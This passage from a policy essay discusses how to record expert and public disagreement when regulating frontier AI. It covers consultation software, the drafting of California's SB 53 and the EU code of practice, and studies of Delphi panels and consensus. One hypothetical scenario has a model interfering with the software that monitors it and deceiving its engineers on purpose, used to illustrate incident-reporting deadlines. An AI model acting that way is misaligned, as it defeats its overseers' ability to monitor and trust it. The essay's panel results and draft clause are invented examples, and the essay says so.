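The order in which people see statements can make this worse. Polis more often shows statements that are new, that many people support, or that help to place people on the map, so statements with little support get fewer votes. This saves participants' time, but it puts objections that only a few specialists understand at a disadvantage, and one of those may be the objection a regulator most needs.

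The 2022 version of Community Notes went further and excluded some dissenters altogether. The software first classified which notes were helpful, then dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time and ran the model again. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep out very low-quality contributors, which is a sensible aim on a platform that anyone can join. But along with trolls, the filter can also exclude people who are often in the minority and often right, which makes it unsuitable for a consultation meant to find out who disagrees.

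The final list can also leave people out, because bridging scores each statement separately and the same people may support every statement chosen. Voting theorists have a criterion for avoiding this called justified representation. Suppose 1,000 people vote and the organiser publishes ten statements, or one for every 100 people. Whenever 100 voters all agree with the same statement, the criterion requires that at least one of them support something on the list. An organiser can choose the list with the best bridging scores among those that meet this criterion, which is a form of representative ranking.

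The protection depends on the length of the list. In the licensing example, 80 members of the smaller group oppose X. If they also support nothing else on a list of ten, the protection doesn't cover them, because there are fewer than 100 of them. It would cover them on a list of 13, where each place stands for about 77 people, provided that at least 77 of them agree on some other statement. The added protection seems worth publishing three more statements.

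### One set of groups can mislead

Polis and Remesh both compare fixed groups, which are set by the organiser or the software. Blair and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of both tools' scores, because people who disagree about one thing often don't disagree about another.

The organiser of a Remesh exercise usually defines the groups, as Konya and colleagues did by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Agreement between men and women on how AI should give medical advice is reassuring, but it bridges a divide only if men and women tend to disagree on the subject. On frontier AI, the important division could be between people who expect very capable systems soon and people who don't, and standard demographic categories don't record that difference.

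Polis derives its groups from the votes, which avoids this problem but makes the result depend on where the software draws the boundaries. Blair and colleagues tested Polis on data from an experiment at the 2007 French presidential election that used approval voting, which let people support as many candidates as they liked. Of the 2,836 voters, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and they came from across the political spectrum. The Polis formula ranked him eleventh out of twelve and put a candidate with more concentrated support first.

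The two formulas also reflect different ideas of fairness. With the same groups of 900 and 100, a statement Z supported by 500 people in the large group and everyone in the small one would have 600 supporters, the same as Y. Polis scores Z higher, at 0.56 to Y's 0.36, while Remesh scores Y higher, at 0.60 to Z's 0.56. For a given total of supporters, the Polis score is highest when the number of supporters in each group is as equal as possible, and the Remesh score is highest when the percentages are. A statement can therefore rank first as common ground under the Polis formula even though nearly half of the largest group doesn't support it.

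Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the participants. To score a statement Y, they would split people by whether they agree with another statement X and check how much support Y has on each side. They would repeat this with every other statement in place of X and take the average. One of their scores amounts to taking every pair of people who support a statement, counting how many other statements the two disagree on, and adding up the counts.

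Their scores also cope better with missing votes. When they randomly deleted votes from the French data, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once more than half were missing. When they imitated how Polis chooses statements to show, its ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the true one. The new scores held up in both tests. Missing votes are a practical problem because in a typical Polis consultation in the collection they used, participants had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes. However, the French data covers candidates rather than policy statements, and the tests may be harsher or milder than a real consultation.

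The new approach also has a weakness, because it counts every statement equally as a way of dividing people. If a company's supporters submit twenty versions of the same complaint, the division over that complaint counts twenty times. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and irrelevant statements, but someone would have to decide which statements qualify.

Researchers have built scores for divisiveness in a similar way. Carlos Navarrete and colleagues, for example, used online votes on policy proposals around the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. They split people by which of two proposals they preferred, measured how differently the two sides rated one of those proposals, and averaged the differences over many such pairs. A score like this would be more useful to a regulator looking for the strongest disagreement than the bottom of a bridging list,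 where statements may be unpopular with everyone.

Community Notes provides evidence that a single division can miss something important. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The second number made predictions about 6% more accurate on ratings left out of the fitting, and a third added almost nothing. The first number corresponds roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, though that interpretation is less certain than the existence of a second division.

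Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that barely divided people politically and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes that were also least divisive on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. The most divisive notes also score poorly when the model uses two dimensions, so X would not have published them under its current rule anyway, and some may just be worse. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the algorithm suppresses useful notes by recognising only one kind of disagreement. But a model with one dimension doesn't show that people at one end of the second dimension found these notes helpful.

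A consultation on frontier AI could easily run into the same problem. Two people may agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether a government agency or an independent auditor should oversee testing. If the software groups people by how worried they are, it will put these two together and treat their disagreement as noise.

### What the public can judge

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process only works for issues people can learn about quickly. It tends to produce readable guidelines, and they expect it to struggle with long technical policies. That rules out much of what goes into a frontier AI rule, such as how much computing power should trigger a safety test.

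Experts can supply some of the missing detail. In the project on medical advice, the first draft required the AI to use "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors then ranked the sources, from medical societies' guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. Similarly, the public could say whether developers should have to report incidents, and engineers could define an incident. But a narrow definition could leave almost nothing to report, so the public needs to see the expert version and vote again, as it did in the medical project.

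A regulator can also use the software with experts. Two hundred engineers, lawyers, officials and company staff could each vote on 60 statements about testing in half an hour. The regulator could realistically ask them to vote on every statement, which would avoid the problem of missing votes. Twenty-two people, the number who answered the first questionnaire of the European policy Delphi, would be too few to form meaningful groups.

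Even then, the votes would show how many people reject licences but not why. Small and colleagues describe the output of Polis as a map for use in later processes. The statements that divide the groups most are a good starting point for a policy Delphi or, if the disagreement turns out to depend on a fact, an adversarial collaboration.

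## Writing a rule from recorded disagreement

Readers can trace several disputes into the final wording of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because their makers published drafts, analyses and some of the objections. Neither document came out of a policy Delphi or an adversarial collaboration. As with Ball and Kokotajlo's article, a clause that matches an expert's recommendation may still have come from somewhere else.

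### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen them.

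The experts disagreed publicly about California's SB 1047. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) focused on whether a law should select models by the cost and computing power of their training or by the risks they pose. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill put strict duties on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, though he agreed with Senator Wiener that the state couldn't wait for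 a catastrophe. Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions.

The veto message mixes an empirical question about how dangerous small models are with a normative one about how much innovation to give up for safety. Trajectory analysis will not answer the normative question. The objection about small models is a reason to cover more developers, and the objection about innovation is a reason to cover fewer, so Wiener could not have met both by moving the threshold up or down.

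### Sixty comments without names

Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. Its outside reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who expect very different things from AI. Bommasani and Singer, the lead writers, took no position on any particular bill.

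The group invited comments on the draft and received more than 60. Academia, business and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. A chapter of the final report summarises the criticisms, including many that the group disagreed with. Some commenters thought computing thresholds were useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but all of them admitted that such thresholds have serious flaws. Others complained that the draft didn't define a reportable incident, or that outside evaluation of AI models was still immature. A few doubted that the state could provide meaningful oversight.

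Bommasani and Singer also say that the group afterwards strengthened its criticism of thresholds based on computing power alone, and put more weight on starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that trivial reports wouldn't bury the serious ones.

This is more than most consensus panels publish about their critics, but it leaves out who held each view and how many did. A legislator reading the chapter can't tell whether two people or twenty wanted to abandon computing thresholds, or whether they worked for companies that a threshold would cover. The group withheld names because its feedback form had led people to expect privacy, but it knew which sector each comment came from and could have published counts by sector.

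### What reached the statute

The Senate had already passed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, three weeks before the final report. At that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener then added duties for developers. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, lists further amendments that the committee attributed to the working group's recommendations. In September legislators narrowed the bill again "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the committee. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

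| Matter in dispute | Bill after the July hearing | Final statute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Who can change that definition | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
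| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Number of people killed or seriously injured in a "catastrophe" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Most of the September changes favoured developers, but the casualty figure moved the other way.

The threshold is the best place to look for the working group's influence, and the evidence there is mixed. Bommasani and Singer warned against using computing power alone and considered general measures of company size, such as head count, mostly undesirable. They pointed out that a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The statute combines computing power with revenue, which is a measure of company size. This only partly avoids the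 problem of using computing power alone, because a developer below 10²⁶ operations has no duties however dangerous its model is.

The group had more visible success with the procedure for changing the threshold. It recommended asking how early a developer can know that a rule applies to it, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to weigh nearly the same three factors in its yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027. The bill's sponsors said they had used the factors in the report.

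The evidence of influence is weaker for other clauses. In its opening findings, the legislature praises the working group's principles and closely repeats several of them, but SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection, safety protocols and incident reports. The sponsors called the report the foundation of SB 53, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They had good reason to, because the governor who vetoed SB 1047 had also commissioned the report.

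In its findings, the legislature partly answered Newsom's point about small models. It conceded that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation "may be needed at that time". Anyone who shares his worry can see that the legislature considered it and decided to leave those companies alone for now.

Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it, some of them unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber of Progress, one of these associations, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the amended bill. The supporters' letter was also out of date, because it praised the Attorney General's power to revise the definition, which the September amendments had removed. The Office of Senate Floor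 Analyses printed both letters in the document given to senators. The amendments were dated 5 September and the Assembly voted on the 12th, so neither side had much time to revise its arguments.

### Europe's list of systemic risks

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society in four working groups. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and released the final code on 10 July 2025.

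The chairs began by inviting disagreement. Their first draft proposed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It also contained open questions for participants, such as how the list should deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

By the third draft, the list of risks that every signatory had to assess contained only cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that developers could consider.

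That change is defensible under the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since even an old and fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and in March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that developers should not be free to ignore such harm. Reporters Without Borders left the process because the drafts didn't address threats to reliable news. Companies pushed in the other direction. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

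The final code kept the four compulsory risks and required developers to search for others, considering fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chairs thus responded to the dispute about the list with a procedure in which each developer decides whether discrimination by its own model is a systemic risk, and the AI Office can challenge the answer. That may be the best a drafter can do when a definition supports both sides, but it also hides a value choice. A campaigner against discrimination might have preferred an open refusal to list discrimination, which she could at least have taken to parliament.

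The successive drafts show what changed, but not who held each position or how many did. Outsiders learn who objected mainly from the objectors' own letters and press releases, so they hear most from organisations with a press office.

The Californian and European texts also shouldn't count as two independent expert opinions. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who both worked on the Californian report, were vice-chairs of European working groups. Bengio reviewed the Californian draft and chaired one of the European groups. If both texts favour published safety frameworks and incident reports, part of the explanation is that some of the same people helped write them.

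### Turning a dispute into a clause

Lawmakers can write an empirical dispute into a law as a reporting duty, a trigger or a review date, depending on how far the two sides agree about evidence.

If nobody outside the companies has the data, a reporting duty can produce it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. If both sides agree on what observation would settle the matter, the law can make that observation the trigger for a further duty. A usable trigger needs a measurement, someone responsible for taking it, and a consequence that doesn't depend on anyone's discretion. If the two sides can't agree even on what would change their minds, the law can at least set a date when the legislature must review the issue.

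The July version of SB 53 dealt with an empirical dispute by delaying a requirement. The working group favoured outside evaluation, while commenters had warned that there were too few competent evaluators and no agreed standards. The committee required audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. People who doubted that enough auditors existed in 2025 could have accepted this requirement without changing their minds.

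Elected officials should settle a normative dispute by making an explicit choice and giving the reason in the law's text. No study can determine how many deaths make an accident a catastrophe that justifies a special law. Changing the threshold from 100 people to 50 was a decision about values, and the legislature was the right body to make it. Another such choice is fairly explicit in SB 53, whose findings describe the aim of warning the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Voters who think small companies should carry the burden can see that choice and object to it.

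A dispute over definitions calls for redrafting the rule. The simplest method is to write down ten borderline cases, ask people from each side whether the draft covers each one, and reword the draft until both sides give the same answers. If they still dislike the answers, the remaining dispute is about values and belongs with the legislature.

Redrafting can also settle a dispute about values without anyone noticing. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, while the September version covered only a theft that led to death or injury. Both versions are clear, so the amendment changed what the state would learn rather than resolving an ambiguity. An official who hears of a theft only after someone is hurt can no longer prevent the injury. The statute has two definitions of a critical safety incident, and only the one in the chapter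 on whistleblowers includes a theft that damages property.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The working group recommended incident reports but no deadline. The 15-day deadline was already in the bill before the July hearing. The committee added the 24-hour rule and described the 15-day deadline without defending it.

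New York reached a different number by bargaining. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that borrowed much of the Californian text. It kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, MultiState notes. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

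When the clock starts may matter as much as the number of hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo, which starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever developers reasonably believe that one has occurred. SB 1047 had started the clock when the developer learned of an incident or reasonably believed one had occurred, according to Inside Global Tech, and SB 53 starts it when the developer discovers one.

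Suppose a developer's engineers notice on day 0 that a model has interfered with the software that monitors it. On day 2 they reasonably believe that the model deceived them on purpose, and on day 10 they are sure.

| Rule | Clock starts at reasonable belief (day 2) | Clock starts at certainty (day 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Report due on day 5 | Report due on day 13 |
| 15 days | Report due on day 17 | Report due on day 25 |

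Under a lenient reading of the 72-hour rule, a report would arrive only four days earlier than under a strict reading of the 15-day rule. Two experts who argue about "72 hours" may be thinking of reports that would arrive eight days apart.

### A panel on the deadline

A regulator could put the question to a policy Delphi of 24 people: eight from developers, eight officials who handle emergencies or cyberattacks, and eight outside researchers. They would answer these questions:

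1. Which of these ten cases should a developer have to report?
2. In incidents you have handled, how long did it take to get from the first suspicion to certainty, and how often was the suspicion wrong?
3. What could the state do with a report on day 3 that it couldn't do on day 15?
4. How many false alarms would you accept in exchange for one genuine early warning?
5. How desirable and how feasible is each option below, and what finding would change your rating?

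The first question is definitional, the next two are empirical, and the fourth is normative. The fifth collects positions and possible cruxes. The results below are invented.

| Invented result | Developers (8) | Officials (8) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report in 15 days is desirable | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Full report in 72 hours is desirable | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Short notice in 72 hours and full report 15 days later is desirable | 5 | 7 | 6 |
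| Median number of false alarms accepted per early warning | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The reasons matter more than the votes. In this invented panel, six developers write that engineers rarely know the cause of an incident within three days and that a company's lawyers will fear an early mistake. Seven officials want time to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Five researchers suspect that companies will put off "determining" anything. Only one official objects that her office has two engineers and nobody to read a notice at the weekend.

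The two-stage option has 18 supporters out of 24, but a drafter shouldn't adopt it only because it has the most support. It also fits the reasons behind the disagreement, since the developers object to explaining an incident within 72 hours and the officials only need to know that something has happened.

The answers about false alarms help with the choice of starting point. Suppose one genuine early warning is worth *k* false alarms, and the developer puts the probability that the incident is real at *p*. A notice is then worth sending if

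*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*k* + 1)

With the developers' figure of 2, a company should send a notice once it thinks the incident is at least 33% likely to be real. The threshold falls to 9% with the officials' figure of 10 and to 5% with the researchers' 20. None of the three figures supports waiting for certainty. The choice between 33% and 5% is a value judgment, so the legislature has to make it.

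Suppose the legislature sides with the officials. A clause based on this map, also invented, might read:

1. A developer shall notify the Office within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a critical safety incident. Grounds may be reasonable even if the incident is unlikely.
2. The notice need give only the date, the model and the grounds for suspicion. A full report shall follow within 15 days.
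3. A mistaken notice sent in good faith is not a violation.
4. Each year the Office shall publish the number of notices, the number that proved mistaken, and the number on which it acted before the full report arrived.
5. If mistaken notices outnumber genuine ones by more than ten to one in any year, or if the Office acts early on none of them for two years, it shall propose a new deadline or standard to the legislature within 90 days.
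6. The legislature finds that one early warning is worth up to ten false alarms.

The developers can see from the sixth paragraph that they lost the argument about values, and by how much. They can reopen the empirical argument under the fifth, because they get a review if early notices turn out to be useless. The legislature would keep the existing 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The clause leaves out the lone official's objection, and the scheme might fail if that objection isn't answered. New York's answer is a dedicated office, which fees on developers will fund. California's legislature would have to find the money for more engineers.

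A real panel should also have the option of setting different deadlines for different kinds of incident. The European code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Evidence of how much early incident reports get wrong may arrive soon. From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a New York report with the same four items that California requires: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials could therefore compare the two reports, though a company might send both states the same text on the same day.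 California also keeps its reports confidential, and its list of permitted recipients doesn't clearly include agencies of other states, so the two offices would need an agreement first.

### How this goes wrong

The most common failure is probably that officials receive the map and ignore it. The record of SB 53 shows how hard this is to detect. In July the committee found a sensible answer to the doubts about auditors, but by September the audits had been dropped from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed all the changes to "opposition concerns" without explaining which concern led to which change. Legislators may have decided that audits were a bad idea, or they may have dropped them only to get the votes. American federal agencies have to respond to significant comments when they write regulations, but legislatures have no such duty. A committee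 could still adopt one by writing a paragraph for each main position on the map, explaining what the bill does about it.

Officials may also pick experts whose views they like. A map makes this easier, because it supplies a respectable name or argument for every option. Newsom vetoed a bill that Hinton and Bengio supported, then turned to Li, who had publicly criticised it. The choice seems to have done little harm, because the group sent its draft to reviewers from several camps. In its final report, the group acknowledged growing evidence of severe risks and recommended duties that many developers didn't want. A governor less interested in the answer could have appointed one expert and sought no other views. It would be safer to let the bill's sponsor choose one of the group's leaders, and to require any official who cites an expert to also cite the strongest opposing argument on the map.

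Recording disagreement can turn every dispute into a reason to wait, and this is the objection that companies with money at stake are most likely to exploit. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows the danger and a partial remedy. For the following year, California's frontier developers had no duty under such a law to report incidents. But Newsom also appointed specific people to collect more evidence, and they finished within nine months. A legislator who wants to wait should have to name the missing evidence, the person who will gather it and the date the rule takes effect if that evidence never arrives.

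SB 53 does not do this for small developers, although they were at the centre of Newsom's objection. Its findings leave them to later legislation if their models come to pose a catastrophic risk, but set no test for when that has happened. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year, but the legislature is free to ignore it. A simple trigger could have required the legislature to vote on the threshold within six months if a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations matched the dangerous capabilities of one trained with more.

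## Judging whether the rules were better informed

No study appears to have compared frontier AI rules that grew out of disagreement mapping with rules that grew out of consensus panels. Such a comparison would be hard now because there is no documented case of a policy Delphi or an adversarial collaboration leading to a frontier AI rule. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), the closest attempt, used language models to play speakers with different values who discussed child welfare and housing policy. False agreement became less common when a different model represented each set of values. The study measured whether disagreement survived the discussion, but not whether it led to better policy, which a government would want to know.

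That leaves indirect evidence, much of it from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer.

### Questionnaires and discussion

In 1968 Norman Dalkey, one of the inventors of Delphi, tested it at RAND on university students. He took questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, because the students would have to estimate the answers and he could check them. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports the results.

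In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaires ran for four rounds, and the students saw their group's median and quartiles between rounds. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that could easily be luck. In another experiment, 23 students answered alone, revised their answers after seeing everyone else's, and then talked in groups of two or three. Seeing the other answers improved the median on eight questions and made it worse on four. Talking improved it on nine and made it worse on eight. Dalkey also cited a separate study of economic forecasts, in which Delphi groups did better on 13 indices and ordinary groups on two. He concluded that discussion made a group's estimates worse more often than better.

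His data on convergence may matter more to an official. Across eleven groups, seeing the other students' answers improved the median on 89 questions, worsened it on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in line with the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a warning that the group might be far off. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, so someone who saw only the final round would have trusted the group too much. An organiser can avoid this by publishing the spreads from the first and last rounds together.

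Dalkey also tried sending the students' reasons back to the group, but this did not improve accuracy. That result casts some doubt on the policy Delphi, which depends on exchanging reasons. However, the students had few facts to offer each other, and Dalkey thought that hard information might have a different effect. A policy Delphi also collects reasons so that an official can see why people disagree, and Dalkey didn't measure whether reasons help with that.

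The RAND experiments carry over best to narrow factual questions, such as how many developers will exceed a computing threshold next year. Dalkey hadn't tested value judgments, though he mentioned some evidence that people's personal values hardly converge after feedback. If this is true of AI policy too, answers that still differ after three rounds may reflect a normative dispute. They could also come from experts who are defending rival theories and won't change their answers.

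### Groups that have to argue first

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to make a business decision. In the consensus groups, members talked until everyone could accept a recommendation. In devil's advocacy, some members attacked a proposal and the others revised it. In dialectical inquiry, half the group built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and then the two halves debated. The groups that had to argue made better recommendations than the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result.

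*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) suggests that consensus groups made poorer use of what their members knew than groups that argued. The arguing groups' recommendations were significantly better than the average of what their members could do alone, while the consensus groups' recommendations were not.

It is less clear that people dislike arguing. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than the other two methods, and this time the participants liked it best.

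Business strategy is more like lawmaking than almanac questions are, since nobody can look up the answer and somebody has to judge its quality. But the experimenters assigned people to their sides, so a participant arguing against a plan had no employer who would lose money if it went ahead. The groups also had to finish with one recommendation, so the experiments support arguing before agreeing but don't test what happens when a panel publishes its disagreement and stops there. A consensus panel could use the method without becoming a policy Delphi, for instance by asking two members to write a rival draft.

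### Small groups that agree

The best experimental evidence for consensus comes from a much larger crowd. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

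The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49.2% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time explains little of this improvement, because second answers reduced the error by less than 3% on questions nobody had discussed.

This result is compatible with Dalkey's, because Dalkey compared single groups of five and Navajas and colleagues found an advantage only when they averaged three or more groups. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people answering alone, and two groups' answers were no better than ten people's. Discussion made the answers within a group more alike but moved different groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could partly cancel out.

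The answers people gave privately after the discussion were more accurate overall than the answers their groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. Five private answers from five different groups beat the average of everyone's first answers. A government with 50 experts might therefore do better with ten separate groups of five than with one panel of 50. The experts would talk in their groups and then answer alone, and the government would publish how far apart the groups ended up.

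AI experts' errors may not cancel out as well as those of the crowd guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower. The experts read many of the same papers, so ten groups could all be wrong in the same direction. Some may also have a financial interest in the answer, unlike anyone in the crowd.

Participants in a newer experiment were closer to the position of an official who has to judge between experts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew about. Some read a debate between two AI models, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others dealt with a single AI advocate, which could be arguing for either statement, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

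When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident voters, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people read the debate and then talked about it for up to ten minutes, but the conversation did not improve accuracy (63.0% before it and 62.2% after).

This is decent evidence for showing readers both sides, but 57.6% is not far above chance, which is a reason not to expect too much. Each debate also had a true side, whereas disputes over values don't, and in some disputes about AI both sides may be false.

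### Regulations by negotiation

The United States has used consensus to write federal regulations through a process called negotiated rulemaking. An agency brings companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff together to agree on a draft regulation. Agreement normally has to be unanimous. The agency then publishes the draft for comment in the usual way. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

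*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined all 35 negotiated rules that agencies had completed. They took 835 days on average. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an average of 1,013 days to finish 12 negotiated rules, against 1,108 for a comparison group of its more substantial rules.

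Even this saving of 95 days is doubtful. Coglianese counted from the day the agency announced the negotiation, while the comparison figure counts from when a rule entered the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that had been timed both ways, counting from the later date, the announcement, made the process look 131 days shorter. Three more negotiated rules were still unfinished at the end of 1996. If the EPA had issued them that day, the average for negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days.

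Opponents challenged six of the 12 EPA rules in court, a higher rate than Coglianese found for EPA rules in general. One of the six required cleaner petrol, and a report at the time had called the agreement behind it nearly "litigation-proof". The American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, sued within ten days of publication because the rule would reveal refiners' data. The tanker lorry companies, which had no seat, also sued, because the rule made them liable for the quality of fuel they only transported. The EPA agreed to revise it.

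Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, called these findings "meaningless". He objected to the way Coglianese had measured time, and pointed out that a new statute had delayed one of the rules. Coglianese accepted the point about the statute but replied that such delays affect ordinary rules too. Neither man could prove much about cause from 12 rules that agencies had themselves picked for negotiation. Coglianese also acknowledged that negotiation might have benefits he hadn't measured, such as exchanging information.

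That is the main gap for this comparison, because a rule can be slow and end up in court and still be well informed. The ordinary procedure does collect objections in public, but it isn't disagreement mapping either. The lorry companies' case applies best to AI. The committee reached its consensus without them, and their objection was good enough to change the rule. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so a committee could easily include them all and overlook the cloud providers, or the small firms that adapt other companies' models.

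### Two camps, both wrong

A map of disagreement is supposed to help an official because one of the positions may be right, but a forecasting tournament shows what can happen when all of them are wrong.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

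| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

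People who gave an event a 25% chance weren't necessarily mistaken if it happened. Four such events are stronger evidence of a mistake, though they aren't independent, because the same wave of progress produced them all. Both groups clearly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off.

An official in 2022 with a good map of this disagreement would have seen one camp that considered rapid progress unlikely and another that considered it very unlikely. She might have commissioned months of work to find out which was right, although neither forecast would have given her reason to prepare for what happened. A consensus panel would have done no better, since any compromise between 9.7% and 24.6% is still too low. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast across the 38 questions, but taking a median can't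 remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

Outcomes can therefore fall outside the range of opinion on a panel. Adding a simple trend line to the map would partly address this. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The comparison is slightly unfair because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Still, if both camps' forecasts fall below the trend line, the official should ask them why.

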